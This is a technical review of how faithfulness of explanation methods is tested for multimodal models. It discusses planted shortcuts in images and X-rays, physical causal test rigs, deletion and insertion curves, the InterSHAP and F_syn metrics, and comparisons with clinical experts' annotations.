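Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when it did not. On dog photographs, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map showing only the tag for the network that relied on the tag, and 0.76 for the normal network. The similarity measure may inflate both figures, since two maps that are dark almost everywhere resemble each other. No heat-map method reliably revealed the blur.

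Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. Participants who did not know about possible signals did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only users of TCAV, which tests for a concept named in advance, rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle says that "some post-hoc explanations may be effective" at detecting unknown signals. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from networks with and without the problem, but an engineer with one suspect model has no sound copy for comparison.

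Hasić and colleagues ran a multimodal version with chest X-rays and their written reports. They put a hospital marker on the X-ray in 6% of 2,182 studies and made it a sign of the label "abnormal". When the marker contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed the marker 97% of the time. Their method gave the image 18.8% of the attribution in studies without the marker and 77.7% in studies with it.

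Hasić and colleagues then ranked studies by how unusual their attributions were. Their method and InterSHAP both ranked every marked study above every unmarked one. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for words and image patches, ranked the marked study higher in only 36% of pairs of marked and unmarked studies, worse than chance. These results come from at most ten studies per group. The ranking also depends on the marker being rare, and the researchers acknowledge that a common shortcut could look typical.

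Training a network to produce better heat maps may do little to stop it from relying on a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added shortcuts. Training the network to keep its heat maps on the clothing raised the share of heat-map weight there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points.

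### Physical test rigs

Researchers can also know part of the answer by building the system that produces the data. For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices. The light tunnel contains a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. The wind tunnel contains two fans, a hatch, pressure sensors, a loudspeaker and a microphone. The measurements have real noise, but the builders know from physics and randomised experiments which controls affect which readings.

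They publish this knowledge as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes later measurements of the second. A missing arrow is less certain, because some effects may be too weak to detect. In *CausalArena* (2026), the GIES method found 72% of the light tunnel's arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it reported were in the published graph. In the original tests, two other methods found the strong effects of the lamp on the sensors but struggled with the nonlinear effects of the filters. On time series from the wind tunnel, a third method did about as well as random guessing.

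The rigs provide ground truth about the data but not about the model. In *FADO* (2026), Shapley values for a model of the light tunnel ranked an infrared sensor highest. The sensor's readings had a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome but no causal effect on it. The attribution may still have been faithful to the model, because a model can use such a sensor to make good predictions. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know which control to adjust to change the outcome.

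Rigs can also expose errors that simulations miss. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on the wind tunnel and found that they predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect of a change in fan load, a failure that the study's synthetic tests could not reveal. Further training brought the predicted response to about 0.7 times the true effect in the wind tunnel, but to between 1.6 and 2.1 times in the light tunnel.

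*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses the light tunnel to test methods that recover hidden variables. The variables were the lamp's three colour settings and the angles of the two filters, and the methods received only images and sensor readings. One method had an MCC of 0.891 on images from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel but 0.285 on real images. The main difference between the two sets of images was noise, partly from the lamp's rapid flicker, so the researchers concluded that the method is highly sensitive to noise.

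A second method is designed to recover variables that two modalities share. It recovered the colours from images and light readings. It did not recover the filter angles from images and angle readings, even though the angle sensors measure the angles almost exactly. The images contained the angles, since a network trained with the correct values could predict them. A third method, CITRIS, failed on both real and simulated data.

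As with simple synthetic tests, Gamella and colleagues consider a test on the rig truly informative only when the method fails. The rig also tests only some of each method's assumptions, because the hardware determines how the variables produce images and readings, but the researchers chose how the variables relate to one another.

### Splitting a cue between image and text

Hasić and colleagues' marker is only in the image, so it does not test whether a method detects an interaction between modalities. A cue split between two modalities would test this. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) builds such a task from pairs of images of coloured, textured shapes, with a rule that requires both images. *SynCo* (2026) uses the same kind of data, with 10,000 training pairs. In this data, however, both modalities are computer-drawn images.

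The same idea could work with real X-rays and reports. The experimenter would stamp a small circle or square on each X-ray and add the line "Desk A" or "Desk B" to its report, choosing both at random and independently of the patient. The label would follow the XOR rule.

| Mark on X-ray | Line in report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Desk A | 0 |
| Circle | Desk B | 1 |
| Square | Desk A | 1 |
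| Square | Desk B | 0 |

Neither the mark in the X-ray nor the mark in the report predicts the label alone, and nothing else in the X-ray or report predicts it. After training, the experimenter would check that changing one mark reverses the prediction and changing both restores it. All four versions of a study, one for each combination of marks, resemble the training data, so this check doesn't require blanking out images or deleting words. A second dataset in which only the X-ray's mark determines the label would show whether a method reports interactions that don't exist.

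This test could separate methods that did equally well on the hospital marker. Hasić and colleagues' method searches for an edit that changes the prediction, then uses the edited study in place of missing inputs. Suppose it changes only the circle to a square, and the probability of the original label falls from 1 to 0. The report is the same in both versions, so f(none) = 0, f(image) = 1, f(text) = 0 and f(both) = 1. The image's own part is 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Editing only the report would attribute the whole change to the text. Editing both marks would not change the prediction, so the search would reject that edit. InterSHAP averages over other studies, in which both marks are equally common, so it should report an interaction share of about 100%.

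The light tunnel could provide a physical version. The light passing through its two filters is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, apart from a small leak. Since cos² 60° = 0.25, a lamp at full power with the filters 60 degrees apart looks about as bright as a lamp at quarter power with the filters aligned. Working out the angle therefore requires both the image's brightness and the lamp's current. The experimenter would have to reduce each image to its average brightness, because reflections at the image's edge also reveal the angles.

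### Features without a clear location

Most inserted features are sharp and distinct from their surroundings, but natural ones can be diffuse, such as a faint change in texture across both lungs. Suppose an image has 196 patches, all slightly tinted, and a network predicts a disease whenever more than half of them are tinted. Hiding any one patch leaves 195 tinted patches and the same prediction, so a method that hides patches one at a time gives every patch a score of zero. If the network relied on a tag in one patch instead, the same method would find it.

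The blur in Adebayo and colleagues' study is one example of this difficulty. Dembinsky and colleagues found another when they compared a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the label and a tint over the whole image. Training on the clothing alone worked best against the square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It helped less with the tint, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed. Heat maps have a similar problem because the same pixels carry both the tint and the shape of the clothing. A score such as ARCC, which rewards small maps, would also penalise a map that correctly covered the whole image.

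An experimenter can add a tint to an X-ray and test whether a method assigns it to the image rather than the text. But the tint is simpler than most natural features because it is independent of everything else about the patient. A real change in lung texture may coincide with older age, a particular scanner and certain words in the report, and no copy of the same X-ray exists without it.

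## Perturbation tests on natural data without known answers

Most real photographs, X-rays and notes contain no feature planted by an experimenter. To test an explanation on such data, researchers usually remove the parts of the input that it ranks highest and watch the model's confidence. If confidence falls quickly, they take the ranking to be faithful.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a vision-language model answers a question T about an image I, and f(I, T) is the probability it gives to its answer. An explanation method ranks the image's patches by importance. The deletion test masks the top 10% of patches, then the top 20%, and so on, while the question stays intact. The insertion test starts from a fully masked image and reveals the patches in the same order. The score is the area under the confidence curve, which equals its average height:

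deletion score = average over k of f(I without its top share k, T)

insertion score = average over k of f(only the top share k of I, T)

Here k runs from 0 to 1. If the answer depends on one patch and the method ranks that patch first, confidence falls sharply at the first deletion and recovers at the first insertion. The deletion score is then close to 0 and the insertion score close to 1. Many researchers report the insertion score minus the deletion score. The same tests work for words, with the image left intact.

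*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) applies a deletion test to a model that judges sentiment from text, audio and video. On 728 utterances, deleting the top-ranked positions lowered the probability of the predicted class much faster than deleting random ones. The area under the curve of lost probability, where higher is better, was 0.137 for top-ranked positions and 0.024 for random ones. Random deletion is a useful control because it masks the same amount of input. Beating it shows only that a ranking is better than chance, since a ranking that finds just one of three important words would also beat it.

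### When either modality is enough

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, show how these tests fail when modalities are redundant. For example, a model may be certain of its answer, so f(I, T) = 1, and able to give the same answer with the same certainty from either the image or the text alone.

The deletion test leaves the text intact, so f stays at 1 however many patches the researcher masks. Even an explanation that marks exactly the right patches gets a deletion score of 1.0, the worst possible. In the insertion test, the text alone gives f = 1 before the researcher reveals any patch, and f stays there, so every explanation gets a perfect score, even a random one. The same happens in both tests when the researcher masks words and leaves the image intact.

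Ky and colleagues conclude that such tests penalise faithful explanations. In this extreme case, however, a random ranking also gets 1.0 on both tests, so insertion minus deletion is 0 for every ranking. This difference does not separate good explanations from bad ones, but it does not favour the bad ones either.

A flat curve is also ambiguous. The two copy models described earlier both stay certain when a researcher masks modality 2. The flat curve is a correct result for the model that reads only modality 1, but the other model can use either modality. Hiding modality 1 and revealing modality 2 would distinguish them, since only the model that can use either would become certain again.

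This ambiguity affects Ky and colleagues' example. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they treat a human-drawn box around the racket as the perfect explanation. Masking that region hardly changes the model's confidence, which they attribute to a flaw in the test. But the box only shows where the racket is, and the model may have answered from the question alone. In that case, the box is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

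Partial redundancy is not uncommon, though full redundancy probably is. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on four-option questions. With text alone, they scored 9 to 23 percentage points (16 on average) above the 25% expected from guessing. With all modalities, they scored about 45 to 55 points above it. Text alone therefore accounts for roughly a third of the models' gain over guessing, and a deletion test on images can reveal little about the questions in that third.

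### Rankings from image tests and text tests

Ky and colleagues then compared eight explanation methods and a random baseline on the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. They used questions from RePOPE, which are about whether an object is in the picture, and multiple-choice questions from CVBench and MMStar. They ranked the nine explainers by insertion minus deletion, once masking patches and once masking words.

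The image and text tests gave unrelated rankings of the nine explainers, with a Kendall correlation (tau) of −0.06. They put 17 of the 36 pairs of explainers in the same order. Tau was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image. With so few explainers, even 0.50 is not clearly different from zero (p = 0.08).

Ky and colleagues call this an "evaluation collapse" and attribute it to redundancy. But they did not measure how redundant each dataset was, and they had chosen all three datasets because the datasets' designers tried to prevent answers from text alone. A method can also rank words well and patches badly. AttnLRP, one of the eight methods, is probably an example. Its inventors recommend a special rule for image layers, but Ky and colleagues had to leave that rule out because it caused numerical errors.

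The detailed results suggest other causes too. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image scores of all nine explainers were within 0.01 of zero on every dataset, so the explainers' ranking is mostly noise. Redundant text would produce such scores, but masks that leave too much of the image visible would too.

A random ranking should score about zero on insertion minus deletion, because revealing a random 30% of the words leaves the same kind of question as deleting a random 70%. But on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, the random baseline scored −0.633 for text. One possible cause is that the "random" order repeated from question to question, since RePOPE's questions have nearly identical wording. Redundancy cannot explain this score, which affects the text ranking from which the researchers computed tau.

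### A joint test of image and text

As a remedy, Ky and colleagues propose masking patches and words together. Agarwal had already called for "synergistic faithfulness", meaning that explanations should capture what a model gains from combining modalities, and they use the same name for their metric. Let I_k and T_k be the top share k of patches and words, and let I − I_k be the image with those patches masked. At each step, the metric takes the four-term difference from the Shapley interaction index twice:

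deletion interaction = f(I − I_k, T − T_k) − f(I − I_k, T) − f(I, T − T_k) + f(I, T)

insertion interaction = f(I_k, T_k) − f(I_k, none) − f(none, T_k) + f(none, none)

The final score, F_syn, is the average of both quantities over all values of k. Ky and colleagues write that an explainer scores high if and only if it finds features that are synergistic across modalities.

Suppose, for example, that only one patch and one word matter. One model gives its answer a probability of 1 if it receives both and 0 otherwise. A second model treats them as redundant and gives its answer a probability of 1 if it receives at least one of them. For the second model, a perfect ranking has a deletion interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 and an insertion interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The table compares the joint metric with the ordinary image test (insertion minus deletion), assuming many small steps.

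| Ranking | Both needed, image test | Both needed, F_syn | Either suffices, image test | Either suffices, F_syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key parts first | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Random order | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Key parts last | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model needs both parts, the ordinary image test already ranks the explanations correctly. When either part suffices, the case that motivated the new metric, F_syn reverses the order and gives the perfect explanation the lowest score. Dividing F_syn by the interaction at k = 1 would fix this example, because that interaction is the same for every ranking and equals 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. The fix would be unstable for nearly additive models, where the divisor is close to zero.

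The published scores have no such correction. They are averages over the three models, and higher is better.

| Explainer | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input×Gradients | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
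| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The top three methods all trace attention through the network's layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat random rankings. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two work like object detectors, highlighting what a person would expect instead of what the model combined.

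The differences between explainers are small, though the datasets are large enough to make them statistically clear. The best method leads the random baseline by 0.029, while the standard deviation of a single method's scores across questions is 0.10 to 0.14. The choice of model affects scores far more. On RePOPE, random rankings for InternVL scored 0.126, while the best method for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.036.

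The sign problem is another possible reason LLaVA-CAM and TAM scored low, since a method that correctly finds the racket loses points whenever the text alone would have been enough. The results for individual datasets are inconclusive. TAM's lead over random almost vanished on RePOPE, where Ky and colleagues suspect more redundancy, but LLaVA-CAM's lead was larger there than on the other two datasets.

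### What the correlation of 0.92 validates

To validate F_syn, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 pairs of images and questions. Calculating the full index is infeasible for about 2,000 patches and words, so they grouped these into eight players. One player was the set of top-ranked patches, another was the set of top-ranked words, and the other six were mixtures of the remaining patches and words. Eight players have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to calculate the index exactly. Its rank correlation with F_syn was 0.92, and F_syn took 11 seconds per pair, compared with 281 for the index.

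The grouped index, which they call a ground truth, is the same four-term difference as F_syn, calculated with the same masks and averaged over more backgrounds. F_syn uses two backgrounds, one with all six other players visible and one with all six hidden. These two carry 2/7 of the weight in an index with eight players. A high correlation shows that two backgrounds are a good substitute for all 64, but not that the index is the right measure of a faithful explanation. The grouped index would also have the wrong sign in the redundant example.

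The correlation was also 0.90 for the random explainer alone. Random rankings do not differ systematically in quality, so this agreement must come mainly from differences between questions. Both measures are high on questions where the model combines image and text strongly. A leaderboard needs a measure that orders explainers correctly on the same question, and the correlation across questions does not test that. Ky and colleagues did not test F_syn on a model whose reasoning is known, such as the two networks trained on grids of coloured shapes.

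### Masked inputs

All these tests also assume that a drop in confidence measures the information in the masked part. Ky and colleagues replace image patches with a heavily blurred version, because black patches might disturb the model more, and they replace words with padding tokens. But a photograph with blurred squares and a question with padding in the middle are still unlike anything in the model's ordinary training data. On the hand-built colour-counting network, such a test's ranking of attribution methods agreed only weakly with the correct ranking.

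*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) provides evidence that lost information does not explain the whole drop. It removed images at test time from models of several designs. Models that combine modalities through cross-attention, in which one modality directly controls the processing of the other, tended to lose more performance than models with looser connections, probably because joint training makes some networks depend on every modality being present. A researcher who finds a large drop could mistake this dependence for useful evidence in the image.

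Masking can also remove too little information. In the sentiment study, the researchers first masked words after a language model had encoded the sentence, when the encodings of neighbouring words already contained information about the masked ones. When they deleted the words before encoding, the model's F1 score fell from 0.639 to 0.607. A deletion test that masks words after encoding would therefore underestimate their importance.

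Editing the visual evidence instead of masking it avoids some of these problems. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) asks a model to explain its answer in words, edits the visual evidence that the explanation cites, such as the strings of a racket, and asks the question again. If the edit is good, the model receives an ordinary-looking photograph instead of a blurred one. But when the text and image are redundant, editing tests something different from masking. Masking leaves only the text to support the answer, while editing can make the image contradict the text. An unchanged answer may then mean that the model gave the text more weight, not that it ignored the image.

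### Agreement between metrics

When the correct answer is unknown, researchers often cite agreement between several methods or metrics as evidence for a result. Agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose two methods each falsely detect an interaction in 20% of models. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of models. If the errors all come from the same masking procedure, both will be wrong in the same 20%, so the second method adds no evidence.

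For the LATEC benchmark, presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 17 explanation methods to models for images, 3D scans and point clouds, one type of input at a time, and judged them with 20 metrics. This gave 7,560 combinations of data, model, method and metric. In every test on images, the three metrics that measure how complex an explanation is agreed on the rank of every method more closely than random rankings would. All three ranked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which tends to pick out a few separate pixels, first and Grad-CAM between 11th and 13th.

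Klein and colleagues find this order counterintuitive because Grad-CAM's maps look more compact and less noisy. They point out that all three metrics treat each pixel independently, so ten adjacent pixels count the same as ten scattered ones. The metrics probably agree because they share this simplification.

The 11 faithfulness metrics have more varied designs, and they agreed much less. On images, the ranks they gave a method varied significantly less than random ranks in only 44% of tests. For occlusion, which masks one region at a time, this share was zero. LRP attention, a method for transformers, came first on three metrics (pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD) and last of 17 on a measure of sufficiency. It also came 16th on IROF, which removes whole segments of the image, although all four of these metrics work by removing highly ranked parts. A researcher who reported only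 one of these metrics could have presented LRP attention as the best method or one of the worst.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and its spread. The spread exposes disagreements of this kind. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which metrics the researcher includes. Several of the 11 metrics are variations on removing important pixels, so that approach counts several times in the average. The benchmark also compares methods only with one another, so a method can rank first without being faithful.

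### Higher InterSHAP scores as evidence for a training objective

Several recent papers use an interpretability score to show that a new training method works. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a training objective meant to make a network learn synergy. It compares the InterSHAP scores of networks trained with and without this objective, using 15 random seeds.

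| Dataset | Without the objective | With the objective | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY (humour in videos) | 5.78% | 7.32% | 0.018 |
| MIMIC (intensive-care records) | 1.34% | 2.54% | 0.003 |

They call this "strong empirical evidence" that the objective encourages "richer cross-modal complementary interactions". The p-values support the narrower claim that the objective raises the score on these two datasets by more than the variation between training runs.

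A higher score does not necessarily mean more synergy, because InterSHAP drops the sign of the interaction, as it did for the copy model. Wang and Wang keep the sign in their MultiSHAP scores, but Wen, Zheng and colleagues do not report the sign. The score is also a ratio, so it can rise even when the model combines its inputs no more than before. If the interaction is 0.02 and the modalities' own contributions total 0.48, the interaction's share is 4%. If those contributions shrink to 0.23 and the interaction stays at 0.02, the share doubles to 8%.

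Wen, Zheng and colleagues ran the same analysis on two smaller datasets, MOSI and MUStARD, but make no claim from the results because they consider the score too noisy to compare methods reliably on test sets of 686 and 138 samples. *HRIL* (2026) nevertheless cites a higher average InterSHAP on MOSI, as well as on UR-FUNNY, in support of its own objective. One advantage of its design is a control that replaces the synergy objective with a different penalty. This control scored lower, so restricting the network in a similar way was not enough to produce the whole increase.

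Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, report higher InterSHAP scores on four datasets, including an increase from 0.25% to 8.91% on MUTE, a set of memes labelled for hateful content. They carefully describe the result as a larger share of interaction in the model's attributions. But their method trains the network on randomly masked features, and InterSHAP works by hiding modalities. The training may therefore change the score by changing how the network responds to hidden inputs, even if the network treats complete inputs as before.

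They also estimated synergy with a partial information decomposition of the features that the network extracts from each modality. The estimate rose on all four datasets, for example from 0.036 to 0.047 nats on UR-FUNNY. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second masking score would be, because the estimate involves no masking. However, the estimate describes the extracted features, not how the network combines them, and similar estimators recovered only about a quarter of the true synergy in an earlier synthetic test.

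*MSCR* (2026) reports higher InterSHAP in three settings and also counts how often a combined model is right when the audio-only and video-only models are both wrong. This count needs no masking, but an additive model can also get these cases right. For example, if a correct answer needs 1.5 units of evidence and each modality supplies 1, neither is enough alone but their sum is.

Liangjian Wen is a co-author of all four papers, so they are not four independent confirmations. The best evidence for the objectives comes from a synthetic task in two of the papers. A classifier uses the network's features to judge whether the texture of one image matches the colour of another under a fixed rule. Adding the masking objective raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The true amount of synergy in UR-FUNNY and MIMIC is unknown, so a rise in InterSHAP could move a model closer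 to that amount or further from it.

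## Clinical knowledge, expert annotation and user studies

Perturbation tests use only a model and its inputs. Doctors can add knowledge found in neither, such as where a disease shows up on a scan or why a photograph of skin has ink on it. Researchers use this knowledge to identify what a model may rely on and to judge whether its explanations look right. They also test whether explanations help people make better decisions. None of these methods shows on its own what the model uses.

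### Visual concept ranking

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) search for visual concepts that influence a model's answers. Their method, VCR, first uses a separate vision-language model to score how well each image in a collection matches each of up to 20,000 words. It then records the target model's internal activity for each image. For each word, it finds the direction in that activity that best predicts the word's score. Finally, it calculates how much a small step in each direction would change the probability of an answer such as "malignant".

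To validate VCR, the researchers drew simple images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. For each pair they trained 50 versions of the model OpenFlamingo-4B, varying how strongly the features predicted the label. They measured each feature's true effect, called the model ground truth, by comparing the model's average output on images with and without the feature.

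VCR's scores had an overall correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six pairs, but VCR failed on the two position pairs (left/right and top/bottom).

For two of the six successful pairs, VCR found the features under unexpected names. "Empty" and "filled" were not significant, but "loops" and "spots" ranked at the top. Instead of "striped" and "solid", the top words were "bars" and "cube". These names make sense for outlined and filled ellipses and for rectangles with and without stripes, and Janizek and colleagues used them in the final results. However, they chose the names after seeing which of 10,000 words ranked highest, so the results for these two pairs are probably too favourable. They also knew what they had drawn, which made the names easy to interpret. With real photographs, someone has to look at the images that best match a word and guess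 what they have in common.

A simpler method, which correlates each word's score with the model's output and ignores the model's internal activity, did slightly better than VCR in these tests. VCR did better when the test images differed from the training images. In training, one feature was present in 10% of positive images and 90% of negative ones, but in the test images it was more common among the positives. VCR gave this feature a negative score, consistent with the training data, for 92% of the models, compared with 18% for the simpler method. However, a second feature predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have ignored the first feature, whose correct score would then be close to zero.

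The researchers then applied VCR to a related model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which judged whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions. Adding example cases to the prompt made this model more accurate on darker skin and less accurate on lighter skin. The top words included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), but the photographs that matched them best showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so ink is a sign that a doctor already found the lesion suspicious.

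VCR's scores implied that ink would raise the predicted probability of cancer on darker skin with either prompt, but on lighter skin only when the prompt had no examples. Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing four purple dots on computer-generated images of skin, and the results matched. This is good evidence that the model responds to ink, because the prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong. The experiment does not show that ink caused the difference in accuracy between skin types. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the ink from real photographs and see whether the difference shrinks.

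They also found that OpenFlamingo-4B gave lower probabilities of cancer when the background was a face or a scalp. VCR had suggested this through words such as "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The paper's discussion says that the model gave lower probabilities to lesions on faces and scalps than to identical lesions on plain skin, but the generated images contained no lesions. The test therefore shows only that the background shifts the output.

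For chest X-rays, one of the top words was "wiring", and the best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they did not add or remove wires to test whether the model relies on them. Patients with wires are more likely to be ill, so the direction that predicts "wiring" may partly represent signs of illness. A radiologist can explain why wires would be a shortcut, but cannot show that the model uses them without such a test.

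### Interaction in models of glioma survival

The skin study reached conclusions about a model. The glioma survival study by Swift and colleagues, which supplied the earlier log-risk example, shows why it is risky to treat a model's behavior as a finding about the disease.

The data cover 575 patients from the public Cancer Genome Atlas: 67 with glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, and 508 with lower-grade tumours. The researchers compared four ways of combining the slides with gene expression: early fusion, cross-attention, bilinear fusion and gated fusion. Bilinear fusion multiplies the two modalities' features, while gated fusion sets the balance between the modalities for each patient. The C-index in the table is the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by survival, so guessing gives 0.5.

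| Model | C-index | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Bilinear fusion | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Gated fusion | 0.807 | 4.5% |

The slides accounted for 37% to 44% of the total and gene expression for 52% to 60%. Swift and colleagues conclude that the models mostly add up separate signals. As a negative control, they tested a model that adds two independent risk scores, and its interaction was zero, as expected. Their formula counts only half of the interaction, but counting all of it would no more than about double the interaction's share. The conclusion is therefore well supported for these four models.

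The evidence for their other main finding, that more accurate models have less interaction, is much weaker. The rank correlation is −0.80, but with only four models, a random order would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. The early-fusion model also did much worse than in the study it was based on, and better tuning raised its C-index to 0.71. The other three models show no clear pattern.

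One of several explanations Swift and colleagues offer for the low interaction is that the models learned to filter interactions out. They consider this unlikely because bilinear fusion has to multiply the modalities. But the repair of InTense showed that multiplying by a feature that hardly varies leaves the contribution of just one modality, so a network that multiplies its inputs can still behave almost additively.

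Another, biological explanation is that slides and gene expression may capture independent aspects of the tumour, but an additive model is not evidence for this. If both modalities revealed only the tumour's grade, a model that took half of its risk score from the grade in each would be perfectly additive, even though the two contain the same information. This is a realistic concern in a cohort that mixes tumour types with very different survival.

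Real interactions may also have been lost before the modalities were combined. A network trained on everyday photographs converted each small patch of a slide into features, which the researchers then averaged over the whole slide. If a gene mattered only in combination with a rare pattern in one part of the tumour, the average might barely reflect that pattern. Swift and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the biology from the effects of processing each modality independently.

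Patients with above-median interaction scores survived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. The difference shrank but remained after adjustment for age, sex, tumour type and general health. The researchers suggest that a high score might mark tumours whose appearance and gene activity point to different outcomes. They warn against reading much into the result, because the score is calculated from the model's own survival predictions. Many quantities derived from a good prediction of survival will correlate with survival. Testing this biological explanation would require other patients, other models and known genetic markers.

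### Experts' marks on heart recordings

Expert annotation seems to provide the correct answer that hospital data lack. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with experts' marks on electrocardiograms (ECGs). A standard ECG has 12 traces of the heart's electrical activity. CineECG converts them into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart, so the two modalities present the same measurement in different forms.

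The researchers used 8,000 recordings to train one network on each modality to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. The ECG network was 83% accurate and the CineECG network 79%. Two experts examined 20 other recordings without seeing the diagnosis or the networks' predictions, and marked the stretches of time that mattered. The main score, the Dice coefficient, is twice the length of the overlap between the experts' marks and the stretches highlighted by the attribution method, divided by the combined length of the two. The table gives the results for integrated gradients, the best of four attribution methods. "Projected" means the researchers summed the ECG network's attributions over the 12 traces at each moment and placed the sums on the CineECG path.

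| Marks on | Attributions from | Dice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CineECG | ECG network, projected | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| CineECG | CineECG network | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ECG | ECG network | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that projection makes the explanations agree better with clinical judgement. They chose the attribution method, processing and highlighting threshold that gave the highest Dice on the same 20 recordings, so the scores would probably be lower for new patients.

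The Dice scores also need a baseline. KernelSHAP and LIME had rank correlations of about zero with the experts' marks, but still reached a Dice of 0.46 on CineECG and 0.42 on the ECG. A map can score this well by highlighting everything. If the experts marked 30% of the recording, for example, such a map would have a Dice of 2 × 0.3/(0.3 + 1) = 0.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 higher than these two methods on CineECG and 0.05 higher on the ECG. Because the experts marked each modality separately, part of the difference between its scores of 0.56 and 0.47 may come from the marks instead of the explanations.

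Even a perfect Dice score would show only that an explanation is plausible. The experts never saw the networks, so their marks would be the same for any network, including one that relies on electrical noise from a particular machine.

Projected attributions agreed better with the experts' marks when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues infer that the explanations find the right part of the recording even when the network misclassifies it. This is possible, but the attributions may also just follow large deflections in the signal, which experts also tend to mark. The researchers observed that attributions were higher at large, sharp changes and dropped where the signal crossed zero. The experts' marks are not enough to tell which of these two possibilities is correct.

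### When the explanation and the expert disagree

An explanation can also disagree with an expert and still be correct, because the model may be using different evidence. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. For pituitary tumours, the networks were more than 94% accurate, but less than 6% of the heat maps' weight was inside the radiologists' tumour outlines. Earlier work had shown that the surrounding anatomy and the choice of image are enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset. A heat map that highlights healthy tissue may therefore correctly show that the network is using a shortcut.

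Akter and colleagues also tested a training method that encourages heat maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of heat-map weight inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. In perturbation tests of faithfulness, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened and a third score did not change. These results show no clear gain in faithfulness, although the scores are hard to compare between two networks that may respond differently to masked images.

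Combining experts' marks with interventions is more informative than using either alone. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about chest X-rays. In the medical model MedGemma, the boxes radiologists had drawn received 3.7% of the attention, while control boxes elsewhere on the image received 4.2% to 5.2%. The study then covered the image one patch at a time and measured the change in the answer. The radiologists' boxes accounted for about 15% of the total effect, but 9% of the attention in the same images. The attention maps therefore understated how much the model used the marked regions, and a radiologist who trusted the maps might have blamed the model for neglecting those regions.

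Results for another model, LLaVA-RAD, show why the intervention itself needs to be checked. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect for its attention to explain, even though attention correlated positively with the effect of covering patches.

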